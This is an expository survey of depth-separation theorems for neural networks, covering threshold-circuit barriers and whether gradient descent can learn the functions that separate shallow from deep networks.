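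In 2024 Safran, Daniel Reichman and Paul Valiant found such a separation. Their target function, the inner product modulo 2, comes from circuit theory. It takes two strings of $d$ bits, $x$ and $y$, and equals 1 if the number of positions where both strings have a 1 is odd, and 0 otherwise. Parity depends only on the sum of its inputs, but to compute this function a network must find the positions where both bits are 1 before it can count them.

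A threshold circuit is a network with yes-or-no inputs whose gates output 1 when a weighted sum passes a threshold. In 1993 Hajnal, Maass, Pudlák, Szegedy and Turán proved that a depth-2 threshold circuit with bounded weights needs exponential width to compute the inner product modulo 2. The standard explanation is again that each gate has only a tiny correlation with the function. Write the function as $(-1)^{\langle x,y\rangle}$, where $x$ and $y$ have $d$ bits each, and put its values in a table with a row for each $x$ and a column for each $y$. The rows are orthogonal, so the $+1$s and $-1$s nearly cancel in any block formed by choosing some rows and some columns. Their sum is at most $2^{3d/2}$ in absolute value, while the table has $2^{2d}$ entries. A gate with small whole-number weights outputs 1 on a modest number of such blocks, one for each possible weighted sum of the bits of $x$.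 Its correlation with the function is therefore at most that number times $2^{-d/2}$, and $2^{-d/2}$ is about $10^{-15}$ for $d=100$. Computing the function from such gates takes exponentially many of them or exponentially large output weights.

Moving this function to real inputs in a ball of fixed radius can make it steep. The corners of a cube fit into the unit ball only if neighbouring corners are about $1/\sqrt d$ apart, and changing one bit can flip the answer, so the slope would grow like $\sqrt d$. Safran and colleagues avoid this by pairing each bit pattern with its own point, with any two of these points at least 0.4 apart. A ball of radius 0.8 in $2d$ dimensions has room for all $2^{2d}$ of them. Of the $4d$ inputs, the first $2d$ hold this point and the last $2d$ hold the bits of $x$ and $y$, with each 1 shrunk to $1/(4\sqrt d)$. Noise of up to $1/(12\sqrt d)$ in each input then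 spreads each combined point over a small cube.

The target function rounds the noisy bits and returns their inner product modulo 2, whatever the address is. It is constant on each cube, and any two cubes are at least 0.28 apart, so its Lipschitz constant is below 3.6 in every dimension. All inputs lie within a distance of about 1 from the origin.

At depth 3, a ReLU network computes this target exactly with $2d$ neurons in its first hidden layer and $d+1$ in its second. After rescaling, each noisy bit $s$ or $t$ lies in $[0,\tfrac14]$ or $[\tfrac34,1]$, and $\sigma(4s+4t-5)-\sigma(4s+4t-6)$ is 1 if both bits are 1 and 0 otherwise. The second layer adds these up and applies a zigzag that is 0 at even numbers and 1 at odd ones. At depth 2, any network with weights at most $C$ and an $L_2$ error of at most 0.05 has width at least

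$$\frac{\exp(\Omega(d))}{\mathrm{poly}(C)},$$

where $\mathrm{poly}(C)$ is some fixed power of $C$. The bound covers threshold neurons and every activation with a bounded slope.

### From average error to every input

The proof converts an accurate depth-2 network into a threshold circuit. Suppose a narrow network has a mean squared error of $1/400$, or an $L_2$ error of 0.05. This error is an average over the noise, so some fixed noise value gives nearly the same error at the noiseless points, and we can include the effect of that value in the biases.

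The proof must also remove the addresses, since a network might use them to look up the answer. It therefore matches addresses to bit patterns at random. Networks of limited width and weight can barely exploit a random matching, for the same reason that they cannot fit random labels on a very large data set. This leaves a depth-2 network that reads only the bits and has a mean squared error of $1/398$ over uniformly random bits.

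Rounding its output to 0 or 1 gives the right answer for about 99% of inputs, because each wrong answer costs a squared error of at least $\tfrac14$. The 1993 theorem, however, concerns circuits that are right on every input, and the network could fail on exactly the inputs with a special pattern, such as all zeros. To repair this, the proof picks random bit strings $x'$ and $y'$ and uses the identity

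$$\langle x,y\rangle=\langle x+x',y+y'\rangle+\langle x',y'\rangle+\langle x+x',y'\rangle+\langle x',y+y'\rangle\pmod 2 .$$

The right-hand side is a single inner product over $4d$ positions, so a pair of strings becomes a longer, more random pair with the same answer. The proof then pads the strings with random positions, an even number of which have a 1 in both strings, and shuffles all the positions. Neither step changes the answer. After both steps, even the all-zeros input resembles a uniformly random one closely enough that the expected squared error grows by at most a constant factor.

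Averaging polynomially many copies of the network, each with its own random choices, gives the right answer on every input at once. Flipping, copying and moving bits only change the first-layer weights and biases, so the averaged network still has depth 2. Replacing each activation with a staircase of threshold gates and rounding the output yields a threshold circuit, which must have exponential width by the 1993 theorem. The original network is smaller only by a factor polynomial in $d$ and $C$.

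The limit on weights comes from both the random matching and the circuit theorem, and removing the limit is a separate problem. Safran and colleagues say the error threshold can rise from $1/400$ to almost $1/16$, which corresponds to an $L_2$ error of 0.25. Always answering ½ gives an error of 0.5. They call the analysis very tight on this basis, though it does not cover errors between 0.25 and 0.5. The theorem holds for sufficiently large $d$ and does not give a definite width for 100 inputs.

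### Inputs near exponentially many points

This lower bound is consistent with the easy approximation on the cube, because almost no inputs fall between the small cubes where the addresses and bits lie. With 100 input coordinates ($d=25$), there are $2^{50}$ small cubes, which together fill about $10^{-123}$ of the unit ball. The low-degree approximation is accurate on average over a solid region, but the error on this distribution depends only on a vanishingly small part of that region.

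The grid of cones pointing up or down shows the same effect. It is hard to approximate uniformly, but the cones barely affect the average error under uniform inputs. If the inputs are instead concentrated at the tips of the cones, a small average error is almost as hard to achieve as a small uniform error. A counting argument then shows that, for most choices of which cones point up and which point down, a network of any depth needs exponentially many parameters. The inner product is a rare choice that a depth-3 network of width $2d$ can compute.

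The bit half of this distribution is more natural than the address half, since inputs made of noisy bits are common. If we drop the addresses and undo the shrinking, each bit is 0 or 1 plus noise of up to $\tfrac13$, and the target's slope is at most 1.5. The later steps of the proof apply to bits alone, so the exponential bound still holds at the same constant error. The typical distance from the origin now grows like $\sqrt d$, but the difficulty comes from the gaps between the corners, since this distance grows at the same rate for uniform inputs on the solid cube, where every function of this slope is easy to approximate.

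The addresses are harder to defend, because they make up half of the input and exist only to keep the distance fixed as well. Real data rarely include a long, randomly assigned code that is irrelevant to the answer and pushes every pair of cases apart. The target is also unusual, because changing one randomly chosen bit flips the answer half the time. The 2024 theorem settles the question as posed in 2019, since no other quantity grows with $d$, but it gives less reason to expect exponential width on real data.

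### The maximum of d numbers

The maximum of $d$ numbers has slope 1, does not oscillate and appears in many practical networks. Safran, Reichman and Valiant (2023), in *How Many Neurons Does it Take to Approximate the Maximum?*, studied it with inputs drawn independently and uniformly from $[0,1]$. A depth-3 ReLU network with $d(d+1)$ neurons in its first hidden layer (10,100 for 100 inputs) can approximate the maximum to any $L_2$ accuracy. For each $x_i$, the network subtracts a large penalty $\alpha\,\sigma(x_j-x_i)$ for every other input $x_j$ and sets negative results to zero, so only the largest input remains. Raising $\alpha$ improves the accuracy without adding neurons.

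At depth 2, a proof using the Fourier tubes of Eldan and Shamir shows that a network of width $d^\ell$, with weights at most exponential in $d$, has a mean squared error of at least order $d^{-c\ell}$ for some constant $c$. This holds for every $\ell\ge1$, so no width that is a fixed power of $d$ is enough for every accuracy.

Here the required accuracy changes with $d$. The largest of 100 numbers drawn uniformly from $[0,1]$ has a mean of 0.99 and a standard deviation of about 0.01, so a constant approximates it with an $L_2$ error of about 0.01. Stretching the inputs to $[0,d]$ raises the standard deviation to about 1, but then the typical distance from the origin grows like $d^{3/2}$. Proving that the width must be at least $d^\ell$ also requires an error that shrinks with $\ell$, and a width polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ would satisfy all of these lower bounds. The proven separation is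 therefore polynomial, and Safran and colleagues leave open whether the required width at depth 2 is exponential.

They also show that the depth-3 width is optimal up to a constant factor. If the first hidden layer has fewer than $d^2/5$ neurons, there are three inputs that no neuron compares directly, and on those three the network behaves like a depth-2 network. At depth 5, a width of $20d^{4/3}$ is enough, which is less than $d^2/5$ only when there are more than 1,000 inputs.

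### The product of d numbers

The formula $x_1x_2\cdots x_d$ contains no frequency that could grow with $d$. In *The necessity of depth for artificial neural networks*, Gonon, Graeber and Jentzen (2026) study this product on $[a,b]^d$, where $|a|$ or $|b|$ exceeds 1. They prove that a ReLU network with at most $\ell$ layers of weights needs at least $(1+1/c)^{d/\ell}$ parameters, for some constant $c$, to approximate it with any uniform error below 1, however large the weights are. A network whose depth grows like $d^2/\varepsilon$ needs only on the order of $d^3/\varepsilon$ parameters, none above 1 in absolute value. They prove a similar result for the sine of the product, which stays between $-1$ and 1.

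The slopes of the product and its sine both grow exponentially with $d$. On $[0,2]^{100}$ the product reaches $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. Setting all the inputs equal to $t$ gives $t^{100}$, a function of one variable. Approximating it on $[0,2]$ to within 0.1 takes about $1.8\times10^{15}$ straight pieces, and a depth-2 ReLU network needs nearly that many neurons to produce them. The difficulty therefore already exists for a single input raised to the power $d$. The sine of the product is bounded, but along the same line it goes through about $4\times10^{29}$ half-waves.

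On $[0,1]^d$ the product $x_1\cdots x_d$ never exceeds 1 and its slope is at most $\sqrt d$. Gonon and colleagues cite a construction by Blanchard and Bennouna that approximates it to uniform error $\varepsilon$ at depth 3, with a number of neurons polynomial in $d$ and $1/\varepsilon$. For a rough approximation, depth 2 is enough. The single neuron $\sigma(x_1+\dots+x_d-d+1)$ never exceeds the product and falls short of it by at most $1/e\approx0.37$. Adding 0.184 to its output gives a uniform error of about 0.184 for any number of inputs.

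## Unrestricted weights and separations beyond depth three

The separation in which slope, distance and accuracy all stay fixed restricts the weights of the shallower network and compares only depths 2 and 3. In August 2026 Safran removed both limits at once, using a target whose inputs lie exponentially far from the origin. Earlier work on threshold circuits helps explain why that distance is hard to reduce.

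### Bounded inputs and the limit on weights

Safran and colleagues note that lower bounds for inputs in a bounded region usually assume an exponential limit on the weights. They need this limit because, as in Daniely's proof, each neuron overlaps slightly with the hard target, and a large enough output weight can magnify that overlap. De la Salle's rank argument does not need the limit, but it relies on the target's rotational symmetry.

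Eldan and Shamir's bound requires no such limit, but it depends on a heavy-tailed input distribution. Cutting off the tail at distance 1,000 would bound the input region and, in 100 dimensions, discard only about 0.2% of the probability.

The lower bound does not carry over after this cut. The probability of an input beyond distance $r$ falls only like $1/r$, while the squared output of a ReLU network can grow like $r^2$, so a network that grows this fast has infinite mean squared error from the tail alone. Eldan and Shamir's theorem therefore does not rule out a narrow network that matches the target perfectly on the other 99.8% of inputs. Safran points out that a bound for bounded inputs and unrestricted weights needs a separate proof.

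### Hiding copies of a hard function

Safran's theorem covers every depth $k\ge2$ and every $d\ge2$. For each pair there is a target with values between 0 and 1 and Lipschitz constant at most 1, which a ReLU network of depth $k+1$ and width at most $Cd^4$ computes exactly. There is also an input distribution under which every depth-$k$ network of width at most

$$\frac{2^d}{2d(k-1)}$$

has a mean squared error of at least $1/24$, whatever its weights. With 100 inputs, this width is about $6\times10^{27}$ for $k=2$ and $3\times10^{27}$ for $k=3$. Nobody had previously proved an exponential separation between two fixed depths when the shallower one was 3 or more.

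The proof starts from the tent function $1-|x_1|$ on the cube $[-1,1]^d$. A network of depth 1 has no hidden layer, so it computes only a linear function plus a constant. The best such approximation to the tent is the constant ½, with mean squared error $1/12$.

The next target contains $2^d$ tiny copies of the tent, one near each corner of a cube. Each first-layer ReLU neuron can bend only along one hyperplane. If none of these hyperplanes crosses a copy, each neuron is either on or off throughout that copy, so the first hidden layer is affine there. It can then merge with the layer above, leaving a network with one layer fewer. A depth-2 network therefore has error at least $1/12$ on every copy its hyperplanes miss.

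The corners of an ordinary cube are a bad place for the copies, since a single hyperplane can pass through half of them. Safran therefore shifts each corner slightly, so that no hyperplane contains more than $d$ of them, and makes the copies so small that no hyperplane meets more than $d$ copies. A first layer of width $w$ then reaches at most $wd$ of the $2^d$ copies. Repeating the construction, with copies of the whole previous target in place of the tent, adds one layer each time and gives a mean squared error of at least

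$$\frac1{12}\Big(1-\frac{wd}{2^d}\Big)^{k-1}.$$

With 100 inputs and $k=2$, a billion neurons lower the error of the constant ½ by less than one part in $10^{19}$.

A deeper network does well because one extra hidden layer can map all the copies onto one another. Suppose the input lies in the copy near corner $s$. The layer rounds each coordinate to recover $s$, computes the small shift that belongs to $s$, subtracts both from the input, and scales the remainder up to full size. The result is the input's position within its copy, so the rest of the network only has to compute the previous target once.

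The layer produces $2^d$ different shifts with about $d^4$ neurons by combining on the order of $d^3$ parities of the corner's coordinates. Each parity depends on a single sum, so $2d$ neurons are enough to compute it. The proof's estimates give about 1.1 billion neurons for 100 inputs. Safran shows that suitable parities and coefficients exist but does not specify them, so the target has no explicit formula.

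### The price in distance

The copies must have size about $2^{-Cd^3}$, where $C$ is a constant, to keep every hyperplane away from all but $d$ of them. The target therefore has a very large slope on the original cube. Stretching the inputs reduces the slope to 1 but puts them all at distance $2^{\Theta((k-1)d^3)}$ from the origin, where $\Theta$ means equality up to constant factors. Even if the constant in the exponent were 1, the distance for $k=2$ and $d=11$ would exceed the largest 64-bit floating-point number.

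Rescaling cannot remove this factor. The corresponding factor for Daniely's target is only a power of $d$. Safran's theorem therefore settles the fixed-depth question for arbitrary distributions, but not for those that resemble ordinary data.

### The threshold-circuit barrier

For most depths, reducing the distance to a power of $d$ would also solve old problems about threshold circuits, the networks of yes-or-no gates that appeared in the proof for the inner product modulo 2. *Neural Networks with Small Weights and Depth-Separation Barriers* (Vardi and Shamir, 2020) proves this for target functions whose values are at most polynomial in $d$ and for input distributions that meet two conditions. All but a small fraction of the inputs must lie in a box whose size is polynomial in $d$, and the probability density of each coordinate given the others must rarely exceed a polynomial in $d$. The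 Gaussian measure and the uniform distribution on a cube satisfy both conditions. Safran's distribution violates only the first.

Vardi and Shamir show that if a network of depth $k$, polynomial width and arbitrary weights approximates such a target, then so does a network of depth $3k+3$ with polynomial width and polynomially bounded weights. A depth-2 network with arbitrary weights can therefore be replaced by a depth-9 network with polynomially bounded weights. Most layers of the new network form a threshold circuit, and the others convert the real inputs to bits and the output bits back to a number.

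Now suppose that every polynomial-size threshold circuit of constant depth had an equivalent of depth $k-2$ and polynomial size. Substituting that equivalent would reduce the whole network to depth $k$. So for every $k\ge4$, if a constant-depth ReLU network can approximate a target that no polynomial-width network of depth $k$ can, then some constant-depth threshold circuit has no polynomial-size equivalent of depth $k-2$.

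| Depth $k$ of the shallower ReLU network | Threshold-circuit depth that a separation would prove insufficient | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | none | no known barrier |
| 4 | 2, with arbitrary weights | open problem |
| 5 | 3 | open problem |
| 6 or more | $k-2$ | open problem, and natural proofs cannot solve it |

The last row refers to a result of Razborov and Rudich from the 1990s. They called a lower-bound proof natural if it relies on a property that many functions have, that is easy to check from a function's table of values, and that no function computed by a small circuit has. Most known proofs of circuit lower bounds are natural. The property used in a natural proof would distinguish random functions from any function that a small circuit computes. But threshold circuits of depth 4 can compute functions that cryptographers believe no efficient test can tell from random ones. If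 they are right, no natural proof can give superpolynomial lower bounds against threshold circuits of depth 4 or more.

### Threshold circuits in 2026

The best known lower bounds for threshold circuits with arbitrary weights are still polynomial. Chen, Tal and Wang (2026), in *Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits*, proved that some function of $n$ bits needs at least $n^{2.5-\varepsilon}$ gates at depth 2, for any $\varepsilon>0$. The previous bound, just under $n^2$, was a decade old.

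They used a method of Ryan Williams that derives a lower bound from an algorithm that analyses circuits slightly faster than trying all $2^n$ inputs. Their algorithm estimates the fraction of inputs on which a circuit outputs 1. Fixing most of the input bits at random makes many gates constant, which leaves a smaller circuit to analyse.

This result falls short of a depth separation because the bound is only polynomial and the hard function comes from $\mathrm{E}^{\mathrm{NP}}$, the class of problems solvable in exponential time with access to an NP oracle. A separation needs a function that a small, deeper circuit can compute.

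Later work in 2026 did not change this. *Almost-Everywhere Near-Cubic Wire Lower Bounds for SYM∘THR and THR∘THR* (Nag, 2026) bounds the number of connections between gates instead of the number of gates. It shows that depth-2 threshold circuits need nearly $n^3$ connections to agree with a certain function, again in $\mathrm{E}^{\mathrm{NP}}$, on even slightly more than half of all inputs. The complexity theorist Oded Goldreich objected that language models seemed to have written the whole text and that it did not properly credit Chen, Tal and Wang. Nag rewrote it, added the credit, and supplied a Lean proof of one version of the bound, assuming nine published results. Nag's follow-up raises the exponent from 3 to 3.5.

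Less is known at depth 3. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026) cites a lower bound of about $n^{1.5}$ gates for threshold circuits with polynomial weights and extends it to sigmoid networks.

AI systems proved major circuit lower bounds in November 2026, including $\mathrm{VP}\ne\mathrm{VNP}$ (Computational Complexity, *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult*, 2026). Those results concern arithmetic circuits, whose gates add and multiply, and not threshold circuits.

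### Where the barrier does not apply

Safran suggests separating depth 4 from depth 3 under a well-behaved distribution as the next step, because such a result would not solve any of these circuit problems. It would need a new kind of target function, since Vardi and Shamir prove that depths beyond 3 give no superpolynomial advantage for radial functions or for functions of one input.

The one-input case follows from counting linear pieces. A ReLU network with $h$ hidden layers of width $w$ has at most $(w+1)^h$ pieces, since each layer multiplies the number of pieces by at most $w+1$. A depth-2 network can compute the same function with about that many neurons, which is polynomial in $w$ when $h$ is fixed.

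The barrier also does not apply to exact computation, where the network must equal the target everywhere in a region. Safran gives a target on the cube $[-1,1]^d$ with Lipschitz constant at most $2\sqrt d$ and values from 0 to 1. A depth-4 network computes it exactly with hidden layers of width at most $Cd^4$, $2d$ and 1, but every depth-3 network that computes it exactly needs at least $2^{d-1}/d$ neurons in its first hidden layer, whatever its weights.

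The proof again uses points that first-layer hyperplanes must pass through. The function $\max(0,1-\|x\|_1)$ has $2^{d-1}$ points near which, in a suitable two-dimensional slice, three creases meet and end. A depth-2 ReLU network cannot reproduce this pattern, because each neuron's crease is a complete line. Each of these points must therefore lie on at least one first-layer hyperplane of any depth-3 network that computes the function. Shifting the points slightly ensures that no hyperplane contains more than $d$ of them. This target avoids the exponential distance, but the theorem does not exclude a narrow depth-3 network that approximates it with an error of $10^{-6}$.

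For more familiar targets, the bounds are much weaker. Safran's *A Depth Hierarchy for Computing the Maximum in ReLU Networks* (2026) shows that, at every fixed depth, the number of neurons needed to compute the maximum of $d$ numbers exactly grows faster than linearly in $d$. However, the bound quickly approaches linear growth as layers are added. The best lower bounds on the number of connections in threshold circuits that compute parity approach linear growth even faster.

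### Separations in which depth grows

Exponential gaps are much easier to prove when the deeper network gains layers as the problem grows. The standard example is Telgarsky's 2016 sawtooth function. It starts with a tent function on $[0,1]$ that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, which takes two ReLU neurons to compute. Each further application of the tent to its own output doubles the number of teeth. After 100 applications, the function has $2^{99}$ teeth with slopes of magnitude $2^{100}$ (about $10^{30}$), but the network has only 200 neurons in 100 hidden layers.

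A shallower network must be wider to produce these pieces. To match the sawtooth exactly, $(w+1)^h$ must be at least $2^{100}$, which takes 1,023 neurons per layer with 10 hidden layers and about 11 billion with three. Approximating the sawtooth is hardly easier, because a network with far fewer pieces crosses the level ½ far less often and so is on the wrong side of that level for a large share of the interval.

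*Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (Krishnan and Mossel, 2026) states Telgarsky's result in a general form. A network with on the order of $k^3$ layers and constant width computes a function that networks with on the order of $k$ layers cannot approximate without about $2^k$ neurons. The exponential slope appears with a single input, so this difficulty does not depend on high dimension.

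Krishnan and Mossel prove a similar trade-off for $n$ yes-or-no inputs. Their function multiplies together the square roots of selected primes:

$$P(x)=\prod_{i=1}^n\big(\sqrt{p_i}\big)^{x_i},$$

where $p_i$ is the $i$-th prime and each $x_i$ is 0 or 1. A network of depth $n+1$ and constant width computes $P$ exactly by handling one input per layer. If $a$ is the product so far and $M$ is a large constant, the next product is

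$$\sigma(a-Mx_i)+\sigma\big(a\sqrt{p_i}-M(1-x_i)\big),$$

because the large penalty switches off the neuron for the wrong value of $x_i$.

Any network of depth $D$ and width $w$ that computes $P$ exactly must satisfy $w^D\ge c\,2^n$ for some constant $c>0$, whatever its weights. Each path from an input or bias to the output has a product of the weights along it, and there are at most on the order of $w^D$ paths. For any given input, the output is the sum of the products for those paths whose neurons are all active and whose starting value is 1, so every output is a sum of numbers from one fixed list of path products. The $2^n$ values of $P$ are square roots of different products of primes, which are linearly independent over the rationals, so the list must contain at least $2^n$ numbers.

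The difficulty disappears if we allow a small error. $P(x)$ is the exponential of the weighted sum $\tfrac12\sum_i x_i\ln p_i$, so it is a ridge function, and a depth-2 network with eight ReLU neurons and a constant can approximate it to within 1% of its largest value for every $n$. Krishnan and Mossel point out that constant-depth threshold circuits of polynomial size can compute even exponentially precise approximations.

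They also explain why a yes-or-no output would make such a theorem much harder to prove. Two ReLU neurons can reproduce a threshold gate with integer weights, since $\sigma(z+1)-\sigma(z)$ is 1 for every integer $z\ge0$ and 0 for every negative integer. So if an explicit yes-or-no function needed ReLU networks whose depth grows with $n$, even with polynomial width and weights of polynomially many bits, no constant-depth threshold circuit of polynomial size could compute it. Proving such a bound for an explicit function is a central open problem.

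## Whether gradient descent can learn the separating functions

A depth separation proves that a small deep network exists for some function, but in practice it also matters whether training finds that network and how many examples it needs. Gradient descent starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them all by a small step in the direction that reduces the error fastest. It can fail to learn a function even when the network could represent that function exactly.

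### Fractals that deep networks can represent but not learn

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019), in *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?*, studied classification problems built from fractals. The simplest uses the Cantor set, which comes from repeatedly deleting the middle third of every remaining piece of the interval from 0 to 1. After $n$ rounds, points in the $2^n$ remaining intervals are labeled $+1$ and points in the gaps $-1$. A network of depth $2n+1$ and width 10 correctly labels all points except those very close to the edges, because its layers fold the pieces on top of one another. A network with one hidden layer needs at least $2^{n-1}$ neurons.

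How well a shallower network can do depends on where the negative examples lie. If many are in the wide gaps from the early rounds, the network classifies those correctly. In the hardest case, all the negative examples are in the gaps from the last round, and gradient descent usually cannot even begin to learn.

After $n'$ rounds the remaining intervals cover only $(2/3)^{n'}$ of the line, and a random ReLU network bends at a limited number of points. For depth $t$ and width $k$, if

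$$n'>\frac{\log(4tk^2/\delta)}{\log(3/2)},$$

then with probability at least $1-\delta$ no bend falls inside any remaining interval. On each interval, the derivative of the network's output with respect to any weight is then a linear function of the input. If the construction has more than $n'$ rounds, the positive and negative examples in each interval have the same total weight and the same average position, so their contributions to the gradient cancel. The gradient over the whole distribution is exactly zero, and the network is wrong half the time.

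For depth 5, width 100 and 99% certainty, the formula gives 42 rounds. The intervals are then about $10^{-20}$ long, which is shorter than the gap between adjacent 64-bit floating-point numbers near ½. The experiments used only five rounds, so they are better evidence that training fails in practice.

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz trained networks on 50,000 points from two-dimensional fractals, for a million steps of a standard variant of gradient descent. On a Cantor set with negative examples spread evenly over the levels, a network with one hidden layer of 400 neurons reached 74% accuracy, and one with five hidden layers of 200 reached 99%. On the finest distribution for the Cantor set, no network with five hidden layers exceeded 78%, and the widest reached 61%, where guessing gives 50%. For a fractal made of five copies of itself, the best accuracy on the finest distribution was 59%. The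 Sierpinski triangle was an exception, and accuracy was at least 96% on every distribution once the width was 50 or more. It has only $3^5=243$ pieces, compared with 1,024 for the Cantor set and 3,125 for the fractal with five copies.

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz conjectured more generally that if shallow networks do barely better than guessing on a problem, gradient-based training should fail on it at any depth, even when a deep network can solve it perfectly.

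### Why gradients vanish on the hardest targets

*The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* (Malach et al., 2021) proves a version of this for inputs distributed uniformly over the cube $[0,1]^d$ and targets $f$ with values $\pm1$. The error of a network $g$ is its hinge loss, the average of $\max(0,1-f(x)g(x))$, which is 1 for a network that outputs zero. Suppose that no depth-3 ReLU network of width $2d\alpha^d$ brings the loss below $1-1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ grows faster than any polynomial in some parameter $n$, such as the depth of the network that computes the target. Then gradient descent from a standard random initialization barely reduces the loss when the number of steps and the number of parameters are polynomial in $n$, whatever the depth of the trained network.

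While the network's outputs stay between $-1$ and 1, the derivative of the loss with respect to a weight $\theta_i$ is

$$-\,\mathbb E\Big[f(x)\,\frac{\partial g}{\partial\theta_i}(x)\Big],$$

which is the correlation of the target with a function of $x$ that does not involve the target. With a smooth activation and a standard start, that function has a moderate Lipschitz constant $L$. A depth-3 network can approximate it by cutting the cube into $\alpha^d$ small boxes and taking a constant value on each, with an average error of about $L\sqrt d/\alpha$. If no such network correlates with the target, neither does the derivative. Every entry of the gradient is then at most of order $L\sqrt d/\alpha$, so the weights hardly move and the argument applies again at the next step.

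The theorem covers Telgarsky's sawtooth, rounded to $\pm1$. If the tent function is applied 200 times to a single input, $\alpha$ can be around $10^{19}$. A billion gradient descent steps of size 1 would then lower the loss of a network with 10,000 parameters by less than a millionth.

The assumptions narrow the result considerably. The gradient must be the exact average over all inputs. Malach and colleagues cite a result of Abbe and Sandon that suitable networks trained on one random example at a time can carry out any polynomial-time learning algorithm, so a comparable theorem for that kind of training would have to rely on unproved assumptions such as those of cryptography. The proof also excludes the ReLU because its derivative is discontinuous, although they expect an extension to be possible.

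The width $2d\alpha^d$ is the most important restriction. The same boxes can approximate any target with a Lipschitz constant well below $\alpha$, so the theorem concerns only functions that change faster than any polynomial in $n$. Hsu and colleagues proved an upper bound for the cube that lets depth-2 networks replace the depth-3 ones, but the depth-2 networks still have width exponential in $d$. The theorem does not cover the functions that separate depth 2 from depth 3, because by definition a small depth-3 network approximates them.

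Malach and colleagues cover one such separation by a different argument. A statistical-query algorithm learns only from averages over the data, each known to limited precision. They prove that such an algorithm can do slightly better than guessing on a class of functions if and only if some fixed list of polynomially many features can. For every subset of the bit positions, a depth-3 network of polynomial size computes the inner product modulo 2 over that subset. If the subset is large, no depth-2 network of polynomial size does noticeably better than guessing, and no efficient statistical-query algorithm can learn the function when the subset is unknown. If the subset were known, an algorithm could simply output the function.

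### Balls and cones

The ball function, also called a ball indicator, was the first target for which a separation was shown to hold under training. In *Optimization-Based Separations for Neural Networks*, Itay Safran and Jason Lee consider balls of radius between 1 and 2. Their network has one hidden layer of sigmoid-shaped neurons with fixed random weights, followed by a single neuron that clips the output to the range from 0 to 1. Gradient descent adjusts only the hidden layer's output weights. The random weight vectors have no preferred direction, so a suitable combination of many neurons is close to a function of $\|x\|$ alone. If that function is steep, clipping it gives nearly the indicator.

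For any radial distribution that meets mild conditions, gradient descent can reach any accuracy with polynomially many neurons, examples and steps, but the polynomials are very large. Safran and Lee's theorem requires at least $12{,}000^4$ neurons, about $2\times10^{16}$, and more examples than the cube of that number, though they did not try to reduce the constants. Nichani, Damian and Lee (2023), in *Provable Guarantees for Nonlinear Feature Learning in Three-Layer Neural Networks*, put the number of examples at about $d^{36}$ for $d$ inputs, which is $10^{72}$ for 100 inputs.

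Without the clipping neuron the network has depth 2, and they prove two limits on it. One adapts Safran and Shamir's width bound for balls under a heavy-tailed distribution, which again applies only to mean squared errors below order $1/d^4$. The other limit concerns inputs that are the sum of two random unit vectors. There, a depth-2 network needs exponential width or exponentially large weights to reach a small error, and gradient descent with stable steps cannot make weights grow that fast. To reach mean squared error $\varepsilon<1/400$ it must run for at least

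$$c_1\exp\Big(c_2\min\Big\{\tfrac1{\sqrt\varepsilon}\ln(d\sqrt\varepsilon+2),\;d\ln\Big(\tfrac1{d\sqrt\varepsilon}+2\Big)\Big\}\Big).$$

At a fixed $\varepsilon$, the time is a power of $d$, and the power grows as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. The time becomes exponential in $d$ when $\varepsilon$ is about $1/d^2$.

In *Curse of Dimensionality in Neural Network Optimization*, Na and Yang (2026) use a similar limit on how fast weights can grow to study whole classes of smooth functions. They consider gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps, on depth-2 networks of any width. For every $r<d/2$ there is a target with $r$ continuous derivatives for which the mean squared error cannot fall faster than $t^{-4r/(d-2r)}$ in training time $t$, however many examples there are. With 100 inputs and $r=2$ the exponent is $1/12$, so at that rate halving the error requires training for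 4,096 times as long. The result concerns the worst target in the class and does not compare depth-2 networks with deeper ones.

Ren, Zhou and Ge (2023), in *Depth Separation with Multilayer Mean-Field Networks*, trained both hidden layers on the cone $\max(0,1-\|x\|)$, again with heavy-tailed radial inputs. The first hidden layer passes a single number $F(x)$ to the second, which applies a one-variable function to it. Gradient flow with clipped gradients reaches any accuracy in polynomial time, with polynomially many neurons in the first layer and a constant number in the second. They train on the exact average error over the input distribution, so the theorem doesn't bound the number of examples needed.

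The first layer's weights start spread evenly over a sphere, which makes $F(x)$ close to a multiple of $\|x\|$ before training. Because the target and the inputs are radial, training preserves this, and the whole process can be approximated by tracking three numbers: the multiple, and the slope and bias of what is effectively a single neuron in the second layer. The proof is difficult because small deviations from symmetry could grow exponentially. Ren, Zhou and Ge show that in the long final phase the gradient pushes the first layer back towards a multiple of $\|x\|$. The lower bound for depth 2, from Safran and colleagues, applies only at accuracy $1/d^6$.

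### Learning a quadratic feature

For balls and cones, the relevant feature is $\|x\|$, which random weights provide without training. Nichani and colleagues studied targets $g(x^\top Ax)$ with an unknown matrix $A$ and an unknown one-variable function $g$, on inputs drawn uniformly from the sphere of radius $\sqrt d$. They kept the first layer random, took one gradient step on the second layer's weights, and then fit the output weights.

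After that one step, every neuron in the second layer depends on the input only through the same function,

$$\varphi(x)\;\propto\;\mathbb E_{x'}\big[f(x')\,K(x,x')\big],$$

where $f$ is the target and $K(x,x')$ is the average, over the random first-layer neurons, of the product of their outputs at $x$ and $x'$. On the sphere, averaging against $K$ shrinks the degree-$k$ part of $f$ by a factor of order $d^{-k}$, so the lowest degrees dominate. The target has mean zero and the same value at $x$ and $-x$, so the leading part has degree 2. That part is close to a multiple of $x^\top Ax$, provided that $A$ has no dominant eigenvalue and that $g'$ does not average to zero over a standard normal variable. The output layer then only has to learn $g$, a function of one variable. The condition on $g'$ excludes functions such as $g(z)=z^2-1$, for which the degree-2 part nearly vanishes.

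This takes about $d^4$ examples, or $d^2$ if the first-layer activation has no constant or linear part. For $d = 100$, these are $10^8$ and $10^4$, ignoring constants and logarithms. A network that stays close to its random start needs about $d^{2p}$ examples when $g$ is a polynomial of degree $p$, which is $10^{16}$ for $p=4$. Nichani and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that every depth-2 network needs $d^{\Omega(p)}$ examples.

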